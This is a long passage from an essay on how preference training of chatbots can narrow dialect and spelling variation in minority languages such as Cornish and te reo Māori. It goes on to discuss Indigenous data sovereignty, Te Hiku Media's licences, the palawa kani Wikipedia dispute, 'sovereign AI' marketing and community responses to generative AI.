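In words, the new odds of *chi* are the old odds multiplied by a factor that depends on the gap between the scores. For any number of possible answers, the same reasoning gives

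π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β)

where π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y to request x, π_ref is the same probability for the reference model, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, credit this solution to the 2023 paper that introduced DPO.

As an invented example, suppose that 60 per cent of Cornish texts have *chi* and 40 per cent have *chei*, that the reference model has learned this split exactly, and that raters prefer *chi* 60 times in 100. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the scores is ln(60/40) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405. The old odds are also 1.5, so the new odds are 1.5 × 1.5^(1/β).

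| β | New odds of *chi* | Share of *chi* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.56 to 1 | 61% |
| 1 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 0.1 | 86 to 1 | 99% |

At β = 1, the majority form gains because its popularity enters the formula twice, through the text and through the ratings. At β = 0.1, the formula raises the raters' odds to the tenth power. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the last row is the realistic one.

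Even a very small preference among raters can make one form dominate. If the reference model uses two forms equally often and raters prefer one by 51 to 49, a β of 0.01 leads the trained model to use that form 98 per cent of the time. Slocum and colleagues make the same point about synonyms, noting that a person with no preference between two words will choose each about half the time, but the trained model may use one of them nearly always.

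*Chei* would not vanish altogether. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with this kind of penalty, the best solution gives some probability to every answer the reference model could give. But a learner who saw *chei* one time in a hundred would probably take it for a misprint.

### What the calculation assumes

The table describes the best solution to the developer's problem, but real training may stop before reaching it. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping early reduces the bias but can't remove it, because training still moves toward the same target. The calculation also assumes that the two answers differ by only one word, that the reward model reproduces the raters' split, and that the request doesn't hint at which form the user wants.

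It also assumes that the chatbot picks its words at random in proportion to their probabilities. If the developer sets the chatbot to always pick the most likely word, it will write *chi* every time, even without preference training.

The least realistic assumption for Cornish is that Cornish speakers did the rating. If the reward model were trained on English, the reward gap between *chi* and *chei* would be more or less accidental and could favour either form. A gap of 0.2 in favour of *chi* would raise its share from 60 to 92 per cent at β = 0.1. The same gap in favour of *chei* would make *chei* the usual form, at 83 per cent, and the chatbot would then be teaching the spelling used by the minority who speak Late Cornish.

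Sharpening the majority's choice is useful when raters disagree by mistake, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of the disagreement in their data is probably random error. If 60 per cent of learners choose the right plural and 40 per cent choose a wrong one, it is good for the model to write the right plural 99 per cent of the time. But the ratings would look the same if both plurals were right, so a developer can't distinguish a mistake from a legitimate variant by counting votes. The developer needs someone who knows the language, or at least a copy of the standard.

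Researchers disagree about what causes the narrowing. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty, because a single setting controls both how closely the model follows the reference and how varied its answers are. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to training for a high average score and describes the penalty as merely opposing it. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) supports that view, because variety kept falling in its planning tasks without the penalty. Xiao and colleagues point to the reference model. They show that even with a perfect reward model, the output matches the raters' preferences only if β is 1 and the reference model is evenly split.

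For *chi* and *chei*, these explanations concern different parts of one equation, but they suggest different remedies. Slocum and colleagues split the penalty into two parts with separate settings, one for variety and one for closeness to the reference. With the variety setting at 1 and the closeness setting at 0.1, the share of *chi* is 61 per cent, almost the same as among the raters. In their experiments, though, quality began to fall as variety increased, and a setting in between worked best.

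A letter that switched between *chi* and *chei* at random would look careless, so matching the proportions isn't quite what a Cornish reader wants. Bock and Bruch allow Tudor Cornish speakers to combine spellings so that the spelling fits how they speak. It would make more sense for a chatbot to use one variety throughout a conversation and a different one with somebody else.

### Lost variety in practice

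Slocum and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on English preferences, then had it write 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. The stories were well written but often gave the doctor the same name, sex and relationship to the patient. Both examples printed in the paper are about a "Dr. Amelia" and her father.

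Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often, increased variety but also produced strings that weren't words. Readers of English can spot these immediately, but a learner of Cornish might look one up, not find it, and assume the dictionary was incomplete.

Xiao and colleagues measured how far a model's choices between pairs of answers departed from its reward model's preferences, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. Standard training gave 2.23 for a Llama model and 1.16 for a smaller one, and their method reduced these to 1.57 and 0.68. They also found that, before preference training, the models often gave one answer vastly higher odds than the other. They suspect this is partly because the answers differed in length, an explanation that wouldn't apply to a choice between two spellings of "house".

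Both experiments were in English and used models that are small by current standards. The formula doesn't depend on the language, so there is good reason to expect the same tendency in Cornish, but any estimate of its size there would be a guess.

There is also some evidence that words typical of models' output reach published writing. Slocum and colleagues cite an analysis of academic papers by Kobak and others, which found that words common in ChatGPT's output became far more frequent after its release. Some of that increase must come from researchers pasting in text that ChatGPT wrote, so the increase doesn't show how much their own habits changed. A later model trained on the papers would learn much the same usage either way.

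### When the output becomes training text

Suppose there are 1,000 web pages in Cornish, 600 with *chi* and 400 with *chei*. Learners then publish another 1,000 pages with the help of a chatbot that writes *chi* 99 per cent of the time. There are now 1,590 pages with *chi* and 410 with *chei*. The share of *chi* has risen from 60 to almost 80 per cent, even though nobody has deleted a page and no Late Cornish speaker has changed how they write.

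The next model starts from that share. Its raters' preferences may also have changed, because many raters will have learned from the new pages. The effect builds up even at β = 1. Suppose each round adds 1,000 pages from the latest chatbot, and the raters' preferences follow the share they see online. The first chatbot then writes *chi* 69 per cent of the time, the second 77 per cent and the third 83 per cent. If the raters kept their original preferences, the second would reach only 73 per cent.

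This loop could be interrupted if learners change the spelling before they post, if developers leave out pages that a chatbot wrote, or if a few productive Late Cornish authors outweigh a lot of chatbot text in such a small collection. The loop is a prediction from the formula, and the evidence from English covers only parts of it.

In *Shaping the Future of Endangered and Low-Resource Languages*, Mothe (2024) asks whether people will have to relearn languages from text that models generate. Mothe is a computer scientist whose parents' first language was Gascon, a variety of Occitan from southern France. They spoke French to their children because others told them it was the better choice. For someone raised this way who has no relatives left to ask, a chatbot's Gascon could easily become the only Gascon they read every day.

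### Te reo Māori and the "ChatGPT version"

Te reo Māori has living speakers, who can hear its regional forms for themselves. "Ancestor" is *tupuna* or *tipuna*, and "all of us" is *tātou* or *tātau*. The main division is between east and west, but some differences follow iwi, or tribes. 1News' *What is real?* (2025) gives the example of *whakarongo*, "to listen", which is *hakarongo* in Ngāpuhi, *whakarono* in Tūhoe and *whakaroko* in Ngāi Tahu. Someone who says *whakaroko* is speaking correctly, and other people can often tell from the word where the speaker's family comes from.

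Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, tried ChatGPT in Māori and found the quality alarmingly good. He told NZ Herald that sooner or later the language could shift from traditional Māori to a ChatGPT version. When a model writes good Māori in a single form, learners have no reason to look for another, as they might if the Māori were easy to recognise as bad.

Keegan's complaint covers viewpoints as well as vocabulary. He told 1News that ChatGPT is "only going to give you one answer", while Māori are comfortable with several truths. His example was the Māori new year, which some people mark by Matariki (the Pleiades) and others by Puanga (the star Rigel). If raters preferred short replies with one name, a preference model could narrow the answer to one name, just as it could narrow several spellings to one.

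Keegan reports from experience that ChatGPT writes good Māori and tends to give a single answer, but the shift in how people speak is a forecast. Researchers could test it by counting *tupuna* and *tipuna* in learners' writing from each region over several years, and comparing learners who use chatbots heavily with those who don't. If learners from a *tipuna* area increasingly wrote *tupuna*, and mainly the heavy users did so, the forecast would look right. A change among all learners would suggest that schools or television were the cause.

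Some people in New Zealand are less worried. Sonny Ngatai, who promotes the language, told NZ Herald he wanted to see it everywhere, including on chocolate bars and in ChatGPT, though with limits on the use of stories and customs. Keegan was also generally positive about AI, provided Māori trained and controlled it.

His remedy is to build tools for particular dialects, beginning with a synthetic voice for Waikato-Maniapoto. In Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led 'sovereign AI'*, he argues that the richness of te reo is in its dialects and that a "general, common Māori language" doesn't always convey it. The argument is strongest for speech and family matters, where dialect shows who somebody is, and weaker for something like a tax form.

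Larger languages have the same problem. *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (Madva, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) attributes homogenised answers to imbalances in both training data and user feedback, and notes that the training text is mostly in the formal variety of each language. In Kannada, "money" is *duddu* in Bengaluru and *rokka* in Dharwad. A company that recruited most of its raters in Bengaluru, a centre of the technology industry, would presumably train its model towards using *duddu*.

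Tests can miss this problem when they cover only the standard language. Researchers in Limerick and Cork asked models to choose between correct and incorrect Irish sentences, and wrote in RTÉ's *Ní thuigim* that OpenAI's GPT-5 did 17 per cent worse than fluent speakers, while open models did little better than chance. The test covered the official standard. The researchers expected worse results for the dialects of Kerry, Conamara and Ulster, but hadn't tested them. A developer who used such a test to choose between models could improve their standard Irish every year without finding out how well they handled Kerry verbs.

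### Other standardisers, and what a chatbot adds

Schools, dictionaries and broadcasters also standardise languages, often on purpose, and were doing so long before chatbots existed. Galician television upset rural speakers, and Late Cornish became less visible because the Middle form had more users and was more common in classes and on signs. It would be unfair to blame chatbots for this. In Cornish, the Middle form's lead in the classroom probably still matters more than anything a chatbot has done so far.

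Learners also often want one form. A beginner needs a word for "house" and doesn't yet need to know about seventeenth-century vowel changes. Bock and Bruch keep the number of permitted variants low to make things easier for teachers and learners. A chatbot can reasonably use *chi* by default if it says, when asked, that *chei* is equally good. But it does harm if it changes *chei* to *chi* when a learner from a Late Cornish class writes it, because the correction implies that an approved form is an error. Developers should therefore test what a chatbot corrects as well as what it writes.

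The most practical reply is that users can ask for the variety they want, but this works only if the reward model takes the request into account. In the formula, the request x would include "in Late Cornish", and the reference model might then give *chei* 95 per cent of the time. Suppose the reward model's raters never saw such requests, so it still favours *chi* by the same gap of 0.405. At β = 0.1, preference training would bring *chi* back to 75 per cent, even though the users had asked for Late Cornish. To prevent this, the preference data need examples in which the user names a variety and the better answer keeps to it.

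The model also has to have learned the variety. Late Cornish of all kinds makes up about 15 per cent of recent Cornish literature, and there is little of that literature. When Mothe gave GPT-4 a text in Gascon to continue, it did so almost appropriately, but failed when the instruction was in English. Mothe couldn't tell whether it distinguished Gascon from other kinds of Occitan. Current models are much stronger, but part of the problem is a shortage of text. A learner who has never heard of Late Cornish won't ask for it, so most people will get the default. The chatbot could follow the spelling the user has used, if any, and otherwise name the one it is using, as Kowethas an Yeth Kernewek does on its book covers.

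Even with these improvements, a chatbot reaches more learners than a teacher does. If six Cornish teachers use *chi* and four use *chei*, and their classes are the same size, about four learners in ten will meet *chei* first. If all the learners use one chatbot instead, almost none will. The chatbot is also available at any hour, and it will write a shop sign, a school play and a condolence letter in the same spelling. Davies-Deacon describes the linguist Einar Haugen's four steps in making a standard: selecting a variety, writing down its rules, extending it to new subjects, and getting people to accept it. A chatbot can select a form and extend it to every subject without anyone writing a rule or agreeing to one.

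A model's default usage also has no identifiable author. The specification for the Standard Written Form names the eight members of the committee that settled it and the Norwegian linguist who acted as arbiter. A 2013 review of problems raised by users led to amendments, and Akademi Kernewek, which is now responsible for the standard, can make more. A Late Cornish speaker who objects to a spelling therefore knows whom to write to. The company behind a chatbot may employ nobody who reads Cornish, and nobody there will have deliberately chosen *chi*. The company could still publish which variety its chatbot uses by default and give speakers an address where somebody reads complaints.

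## Who may control a language's data

Suppose a linguist recorded a Māori woman in 1970 telling a story about her family, and the tape is now in a university archive. A company wants to train a speech model on it. One of the woman's grandchildren agrees, but a cousin objects because the story is also about other relatives. The linguist, the university, the grandchild, the cousin and the woman's tribe might each claim some control over the tape, on different grounds: copyright in the recording, ownership of the language, guardianship of the recording, and data sovereignty.

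### Copyright, ownership, guardianship and data sovereignty

Copyright gives someone temporary control over a particular work, such as a story, textbook or recording. The copyright in an old tape often belongs to the person who made it or that person's employer, not to the speaker. Copyright doesn't cover the language itself. In *Can you own a language?* (Robertson, The Verge, 2014), intellectual property lawyer Brad Newberg says that US law treats the words of a language as facts, which nobody can copyright. On this view, anyone may list the words that a dictionary contains, but copying its example sentences might infringe copyright. Copyright also expires, so anyone, including an AI developer, can copy a word list from the 1830s.

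Owning a language would go much further, because an owner could decide who may speak it, teach it or write about it. James Cooke Brown, who invented a language called Loglan, allegedly demanded royalties from a man who had made flashcards, claiming copyright in the individual words. But the court case was about the name "Loglan", which the court ruled was the generic name of a language.

"Ownership" can also describe a social relationship, as at Hopevale in Queensland, where people owned languages they couldn't speak. A language worker in Tasmania told Morse (2026), in *‘Marmanar’*, that by traditional belief "the Country has the language" and people don't. "Country" here means the land the language comes from. Courts don't enforce either idea, but people may still feel strongly bound by them.

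Kaitiakitanga, or guardianship, is a Māori concept of a duty of care, from *tiaki*, to guard or look after. Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster and technology organisation that belongs to five tribes in New Zealand's far north, explains in *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022) that it is the guardian of its recordings, not their owner. An owner can usually sell a tape or throw it away, but a guardian has obligations to the people on the tape, their ancestors and their descendants. A guardian would therefore have to take the cousin's objection seriously even if it also held the copyright.

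Data sovereignty is a people's right to govern how data about or from them are collected and used. The Tertiary Education Commission's *The principles of Māori data sovereignty* defines Māori data as information about or from Māori people, language, culture, resources or environments. That includes the tape, a stranger's transcript of it, and government statistics about the woman's tribe. The right belongs mainly to the group, as Kukutai (2024) points out in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, so the grandchild's consent may not be enough.

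If a university holds the copyright to a tape of a tribe's language, it could license the tape to a company even if the tribe objects on grounds of data sovereignty. A court would probably side with the university.

### What the UN Declaration and the data principles ask for

Two articles of the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, matter most here. Article 13 recognises a right to revitalise, use and develop languages, oral traditions and writing systems, and to pass them on to future generations. Article 31 recognises a right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, along with intellectual property over them. Its examples include oral traditions, literatures, designs and seeds.

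Neither article plainly lets a people stop others from using its language. Article 13 recognises a right to use languages, not to exclude others from them. Article 31 covers control but doesn't name languages, so a community that claims control over a whole language has to argue that the language is part of its cultural heritage. That interpretation is reasonable, but it isn't explicit in the text. The claim to the woman's story is simpler, because the story is arguably an oral tradition.

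The Declaration also has little force in national courts unless a country writes it into law. Other principles are voluntary, and the best known are the CARE principles, which an international network published in 2019. According to the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025), they complement the earlier FAIR principles, which call for scientific data to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. An archive could meet every FAIR requirement with recordings whose speakers never agreed to share them.

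CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under the first two, Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them and should have the power to govern those data, including how the data represent them. Responsibility means that people who work with the data should build good relationships and help communities develop their own skills. They should also support "indigenous languages and worldviews", according to the list that ELOKA, an Arctic data service, reproduces. Ethics covers harm, justice and future use. Future use matters for old recordings because people recorded in 1970 could not have agreed to let their speech be used to train a chatbot.

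Te Mana Raraunga (2018), the Māori Data Sovereignty Network, has six principles of its own. The right-hand column below applies them to the imaginary tape.

| Principle | What it asks for | The 1970 tape |
|---|---|---|
| Rangatiratanga (authority) | Māori control Māori data, including where people store them | The company can't rely on the university's permission alone |
| Whakapapa (relationships) | Data carry a record of their origin and purpose | The file names the speaker and explains why she was recorded |
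| Whanaungatanga (obligations) | People balance individual rights against the group's, which sometimes prevail | The grandchild's consent doesn't settle the matter |
| Kotahitanga (collective benefit) | Māori benefit and gain the skills to do the work | The company might train Māori engineers |
| Manaakitanga (reciprocity) | Users respect people's dignity and get free, prior and informed consent | The company explains what the model will do before asking |
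| Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) | Māori decide which data are restricted (tapu) or open (noa) | The family or tribe can keep part of the story private |

These principles require Māori to make the decision and give the group's interests some weight against an individual's, but they don't settle whether the grandchild's or the cousin's wishes should prevail. *Māori Data Sovereignty Licences* (Taiuru, 2021) adds a right to request the removal of data that are biased against Māori or contrary to Māori custom. An archive could honour such a request much more easily than a developer that has already trained a model on the data.

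### Te Hiku Media's licence

Te Hiku Media practises guardianship through its Kaitiakitanga License, which has separate versions for different tools. The version for its programming interface, the *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, explains that Te Hiku doesn't make everything public because most Indigenous people may lack the resources to benefit from public tools and data, so open access could expose them to being "colonised digitally". Whoever has the most engineers and computers can do the most with free recordings, and could sell the results back to the people who made the recordings. In *Kaitiaki*, Jones, Mahelona, Duncan and colleagues (2025), who all work for Te Hiku, argue that open data harm the development of Indigenous language tools.

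The programming interface lets other people's software use Te Hiku's speech and language tools. Te Hiku keeps guardianship of the tools, and any person or group that sends data through them keeps guardianship of that data. Kukutai lists the forbidden uses as surveillance, tracking, building collections of Māori text or speech, mining Māori data, and anything else inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty. Users must sign a binding agreement before getting access.

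A second version, the *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, forbids using Te Hiku's transcription service, Kaituhi, to build Māori datasets or language models. Without that clause, a company could transcribe thousands of hours of Māori radio with Kaituhi and train a rival model on the transcripts. Under the version for Rongo, a pronunciation app, Te Hiku Media receives only the recordings that users choose to share. It becomes the guardian of those recordings and may use them to improve its speech models.

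Creative Commons, an organisation that writes standard licences, has an open licence for New Zealand that lets anyone in the world edit, translate and distribute a work if they credit the author. By the usual definition, an open-source software licence can't exclude particular users or purposes. Te Hiku does exclude several purposes, and it says in *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* that it will prioritise requests from Indigenous communities and those who support them. It also expects any benefit from the data to return to the data's source.

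Te Hiku calls its licence a "living license" that will change as necessary. This lets Te Hiku respond to uses that nobody foresaw, but it also makes the tools riskier to build on. A small app developer might reasonably prefer a licence whose terms can't change after the app is finished.

To enforce the licence, Te Hiku relies on the legal system it is trying to adapt. It claims ordinary copyright in the licence text, which others may not reuse without its approval, and users are bound because they signed a contract. A company that copies Māori text from a newspaper's website hasn't signed that contract, so it isn't bound by it. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy, although the law recognises the Māori language as a *taonga*, or treasure.

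Guardianship can also work under other terms. Taiuru adapted the licence for families, tribes and Māori organisations. Under that version, anyone may use the data and pass them on with the licence attached, but may not sell them or use them commercially.

### palawa kani and Wikipedia

palawa kani, written without capitals, is a revived Aboriginal language of Tasmania. In the Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre's *About palawa kani, the language of Tasmanian Aborigines*, the centre estimates that people spoke between eight and 16 languages on the island before colonisation. Too little survives of any one of them to rebuild it. People at community workshops in 1993 and 1994 therefore agreed to retrieve a single language from the records of them all.

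More than twenty Europeans had written down words, each using the spelling habits of their own language. For each word, the centre's researchers compare all the recorded spellings, write out the sounds each could represent, and choose the most likely pronunciation. They work out the meaning in a similar way, giving more weight to reliable recorders. They also collected over 200 words, phrases and fragments of song that Aboriginal people still remembered in the twentieth century. The centre objects when people take "reconstructed" to mean invented.

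People can make mistakes when they simply take words from the old lists. For example, some people use the phrase "yah! tahwattya" as a greeting. The first word does mean "hello", but the second refers to a respiratory illness. A surgeon wrote it down at Wybalenna, a settlement where Aboriginal people were dying of introduced diseases, and recorded one version as a greeting. The speaker was probably telling him that they were ill.

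The centre's *Policy and Protocol for Use of palawa kani Aboriginal Language* (2019) lets anyone use the language's place names. Tasmanian Aboriginal people need no permission to use the language for their own purposes, but a non-Aboriginal person or organisation must apply and explain the purpose and intended audience. The centre can approve greetings, names of plants and animals, and other simple words, provided the user displays an acknowledgement. Dictionaries and materials for learning the full language are available only within the Aboriginal community.

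In July 2012, the Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre asked the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, to remove English Wikipedia's article on palawa kani. The foundation refused. According to Computerworld's *Monkey selfie, aboriginal language among Wikipedia copyright takedown requests*, the foundation thought the centre was claiming copyright over the whole language. It replied that copyright can't stop people from using or discussing a language, and that accepting such a broad claim would have "chilled free speech" and harmed research and education.

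Besides copyright, the centre relied on the UN Declaration. Its language coordinator, Annie Reynolds, told Robertson that the Declaration gave the centre rights over the entire language, though she accepted that courts couldn't enforce them unless countries adopted them into law. Her practical reason for withholding the language from the public was that Aboriginal people themselves should first be "familiar and competent with it". When a lawyer for the foundation wrote that the article would help to strengthen and spread palawa kani, Reynolds was angry that the foundation assumed wider use by outsiders was a benefit.

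Wikimedia was right about the law and right to worry about the consequences. If one organisation could control all discussion of a language, it could prevent journalists from reporting on this dispute, or another Aboriginal group from publishing its own research into the same words. But Wikipedia's editors could still have respected part of the request. An encyclopedia can leave out word lists and sample texts and still explain how people revived a language.

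Reynolds later said in Global Voices' *The Internet Presents Opportunities and Challenges for Revitalizing Tasmania's Aboriginal Language* that most of the article was wrong and that some of it was copied from the centre's teaching materials without permission. A request about the copied passages alone would have had a better legal basis. The errors were harder to deal with because the centre couldn't publicly correct a wrong word without publishing the right one.

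The centre has since released more of the language. In November 2025 it launched an app with over 300 place names and their pronunciations. Its developer, Ionata, describes the app in *Advancing Language Research and Revival*.

### The argument for collective control

The case for restrictions like these can be put in four steps:

1. Outsiders have repeatedly taken Indigenous peoples' knowledge and recordings without consent, and have harmed them by doing so.
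2. A language is something a people inherits together, so no individual member can give it away.
3. A people trying to revive its language needs some control over how others use it.
4. The people should therefore control the language's data collectively.

Plenty of evidence supports the first step, which gives developers a good reason to ask before taking more, and perhaps gives libraries a reason to share control of what they already hold. Yet palawa kani exists partly because colonial recorders wrote words down, often in terrible circumstances. Past wrongs also don't settle how a community may treat someone who learned the language from a public book and harmed nobody.

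In The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* (2025), Māori computer scientist Kevin Shedlock defended the second step, calling individual ownership of data a very Pākehā (European New Zealander) idea because many people hold the knowledge of a family or tribe at once. This argument applies well to the tape, since the woman's story is also about her relatives. But English is a shared inheritance too, and its speakers don't get to decide who uses it. The grandchild can't sell the story alone because it is shared, but that doesn't explain why outsiders should need permission to say "hello" in the language.

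The argument for excluding outsiders depends mostly on the third step. Suppose 200 people are learning palawa kani from the centre, while 2,000 businesses and hobbyists post words they found in old lists. A child who looked up a greeting online would mostly see the outsiders' versions, and might learn the one about illness. English speakers don't have this problem, because outsiders couldn't outnumber them so easily. The argument would weaken as more Aboriginal people became fluent enough to correct mistakes.

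Not every revival needs such control. Cornish has public textbooks and a published spelling standard, and Hebrew gained millions of speakers without anyone restricting it to one community. The Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre reports that people of all ages can now speak palawa kani. Its restrictions may have helped, but nobody has revived the same language openly for comparison. The argument is strongest for a small community that outsiders could overwhelm. It supports control over recordings, teaching materials and commercial uses while that danger lasts, but not over every use of every word.

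### Three objections

Nobody can legally own a language, but the argument above doesn't depend on ownership. An archive can keep a tape private, a broadcaster can make users sign an agreement, and a company can respect a request that no court would enforce. In 2001, Māori objected to Lego's use of Polynesian names for its Bionicle toys, and Lego responded without anyone having to establish who owned the words. Robertson reports that Lego kept the existing sets on sale but promised to remove the most offensive words from future ones and to write a code of conduct.

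Voluntary restraint is weaker than law. Kukutai describes digital labels that communities can attach to material in public collections to explain how they want people to use it. The Passamaquoddy, a people of north-eastern North America, have labelled recordings of their language made in 1890. A librarian can read and follow such a label, but a program that gathers training data may well ignore it.

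Another objection is that nobody clearly speaks for the community. In Tasmania, for example, the centre describes palawa kani as the island's only Aboriginal language today. But in January 2026, Morse reported that the Circular Head Aboriginal Corporation had begun teaching Marmanar, a north-western language that it is reviving from more than 400 archival translations. Rodney Dillon, co-chair of an alliance of seven Aboriginal groups that includes the corporation, says in SBS News' *'We've seen disrespect and ignorance'* that "we're not all under palawa kani".

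The disagreement also appeared in a government consultation about place names. The Tasmanian Department of Premier and Cabinet's *Issue 4* reports that all ten respondents to one question wanted names to draw on other Tasmanian languages as well. One submission called palawa kani "contrived", and another came from people who said they would have been more supportive if the centre had consulted them. We can't infer what most Tasmanian Aboriginal people think from ten respondents who chose to write in, some of them not Aboriginal, but their responses show that the centre's authority is contested.

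This is a good reason to doubt any organisation that claims control over everything in a language, but not a reason to let a developer decide instead, since the developer represents even fewer of the people involved. An organisation can also make a narrower claim. Taiuru points out that no single body represents Māori, but Te Hiku's licences largely avoid this problem because each group remains the guardian of what it uploads. A southern tribe can therefore use Kaituhi without accepting that a northern broadcaster speaks for it.

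Narrower claims won't settle every dispute in Tasmania, where the two revivals draw on some of the same colonial records. The centre approves uses of palawa kani only if they don't appear alongside "inauthentic forms" of the language. If it considered a Marmanar word inauthentic, a school that wanted to display that word with palawa kani would have to choose between them.

The most immediate objection to restrictions is that they deprive learners of tools. A non-Aboriginal teacher can't buy a palawa kani dictionary, and a descendant without contact with the centre may find it hard to get one. Te Hiku acknowledges that it is too small to answer every request for its licence and advice, so some worthwhile projects are probably delayed or abandoned. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* also warns that a community that locks up its knowledge out of fear may keep it from its own people and stop it being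 passed on.

But a community can give some people access to its data and still control it. About 84 per cent of the members of Te Hiku's tribes live outside the far north, and Te Hiku's online archive lets them hear local speakers while Te Hiku keeps control of the recordings. A community could likewise give its members a dictionary app without releasing the underlying files for anyone to train on. This still leaves out learners with no connection to the community. Whether that is fair depends on how far one accepts the argument about revival, and leaving them out is harder to justify when the language has more fluent speakers.

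### Controlling data without controlling values

A community may have little effect on a chatbot even if it completely controls its own data. If it keeps all its recordings private, a developer may still be able to build a fluent model from a Bible translation, old word lists and online posts, then use preferences gathered in English to shape how the model answers.

Withholding the recordings could make the model worse in one respect, because it would learn only from outsiders' texts. A model that knew Tasmanian words only from the colonial lists might teach people to say "yah! tahwattya". It could also describe the language in terms its community rejects. The centre withheld its dictionary, but that did not prevent a language model from calling palawa kani a "constructed revival language" in *Palawa kani*, an English article it wrote for LLMpedia.

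Control over a language's data is neither enough to give a community control over a model's values nor strictly necessary for it. A developer could license elders' recordings, pay the agreed fee and follow every condition about storage. The model might then pronounce words as the elders do, yet still recite a restricted ceremony in full because its English-speaking raters preferred complete answers. Conversely, a developer could let elders write the rules about ceremonies and approve the raters without obtaining any recordings from them.

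Māori data is usually defined as information from or about Māori people. That includes Māori speakers' ratings of a chatbot's answers, but not Americans' ratings of its answers in English, even though the American ratings may have more influence on how the chatbot replies in Māori. A company could therefore comply fully with Māori data sovereignty without ever asking Māori about those ratings.

Tikanga in Technology's *Principles of Māori Algorithmic Sovereignty* (2023) extends the claim of control from data to algorithms. For a chatbot, that control would have to include the power to choose the raters, write the rules for refusals, and delay a release if the model fails a test. A community could ask for these powers in return for its recordings. It would have bargaining power if the developer needed the recordings, for example to build a convincing voice, but the developer could refuse if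 scraped text were good enough.

### "Sovereign AI" as a product

Technology companies now advertise data centres, cloud services and language models as "sovereign". Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) studied this marketing in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, especially blog posts by NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI chips. They found companies presenting models for smaller languages as a way to preserve culture. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that sovereign AI can "codify" a society's culture, history and common sense.

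Yew and colleagues worry that the companies selling the technology will end up deciding what sovereignty means. They compare these companies with foreign oil firms in the twentieth-century Middle East, which spoke of partnership and trained local workers to operate equipment but kept research and engineering elsewhere. For example, NVIDIA's NeMo software for building models is open source, but businesses need a licence to run it in production, priced by the number of chips they use. A customer could own its data and still depend on the company that supplies everything else.

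They also question who does the work behind models that companies promote as preserving culture. Such a company may still pay a language's speakers very little for their judgement. Scale AI, which recruits people to label data and rate answers, reportedly paid $21.55 an hour for work in German and $1.43 for work in Telugu, an Indian language.

This evidence is mostly about marketing and history, so it doesn't show that any particular community lost control by buying such a system. Yew and colleagues also concede that the comparison is imperfect, because oil firms bought a resource from countries, while AI firms are selling one to them. Still, their argument gives a buyer good reason not to rely on the label alone.

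For a minority language, a further problem is that "sovereign" usually refers to a state. Indigenous nations in Canada developed their principles of data ownership and control in 1998 to assert their rights against the federal government. A data centre in New Zealand would keep Māori data in the country, as Te Mana Raraunga wants, but the government or a foreign company could still control the system. A state may also want a model's answers to reflect official views. South Korea's efforts to build national models gained momentum after GPT-4 described the ownership of some islands as disputed, contrary to the government's position. A government with that aim might be no more willing than a foreign company to let a minority set the model's values.

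"Sovereign AI" can also mean something much closer to data sovereignty. People at the University of Waikato, for example, use the term for Māori-led work. To tell which meaning applies, a community could ask whether it can change the model without the seller's help, as Yew and colleagues suggest. It could also ask who chose the raters, who decides what the model refuses, and what happens to the community's recordings when the contract ends.

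## What communities have done: refusing, restricting and building

In January 2026, a group of Cornish writers, teachers, learners and speakers asked everyone who works with the language to stop using AI that generates text or images. Te Hiku Media in New Zealand has built its own speech recogniser, and a computer scientist from the Big Pine Paiute Tribe in California has built a translator whose language model never handles Paiute. These choices give communities control over different things, but none has yet given them control over the preferences that shape a general chatbot.

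### Cornish speakers who refuse

The Cornish group addressed its open letter, *Call for Cornish language orgs to reject GenAI* (2026), to seven organisations, including Cornwall Council, the schools programme Go Cornish and the society Kowethas an Yeth Kernewek. The signatories want them to stop using generative AI and to stop promoting or publishing anything made with it.

They accept that such tools could be useful "in another world", but they object to the drinking water AI uses, the resources companies take from poorer countries, the electronic waste they leave there, and the loss of work among artists and language experts. They also think AI flattens languages, and that a small language is especially likely to be "drowned by slop". A developer who trained a chatbot on Cornish speakers' own preferences might address the concern about flattening, but not the others.

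The letter has 52 signatures, 49 of them verified. That is a lot for a language with about 500 advanced speakers, but it doesn't mean a tenth of them signed. Some signatories are students, a few are organisations, and others live as far away as Vancouver and Melbourne. There was also no opposing letter for people who disagreed to sign.

One of the seven organisations had already agreed to most of this. Kowethas Yeth Kernewek's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025), dated a month before the letter, commits the society not to use or encourage generative AI, and not to publish anything AI wrote, even in part. The society will also warn the public about poor AI-generated Cornish and work with partners on a directory of trustworthy human-made material. It won't let anyone train AI on data it holds or owns the copyright in. But it promises to keep reviewing the evidence and talking to the wider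 community, so the policy could change.

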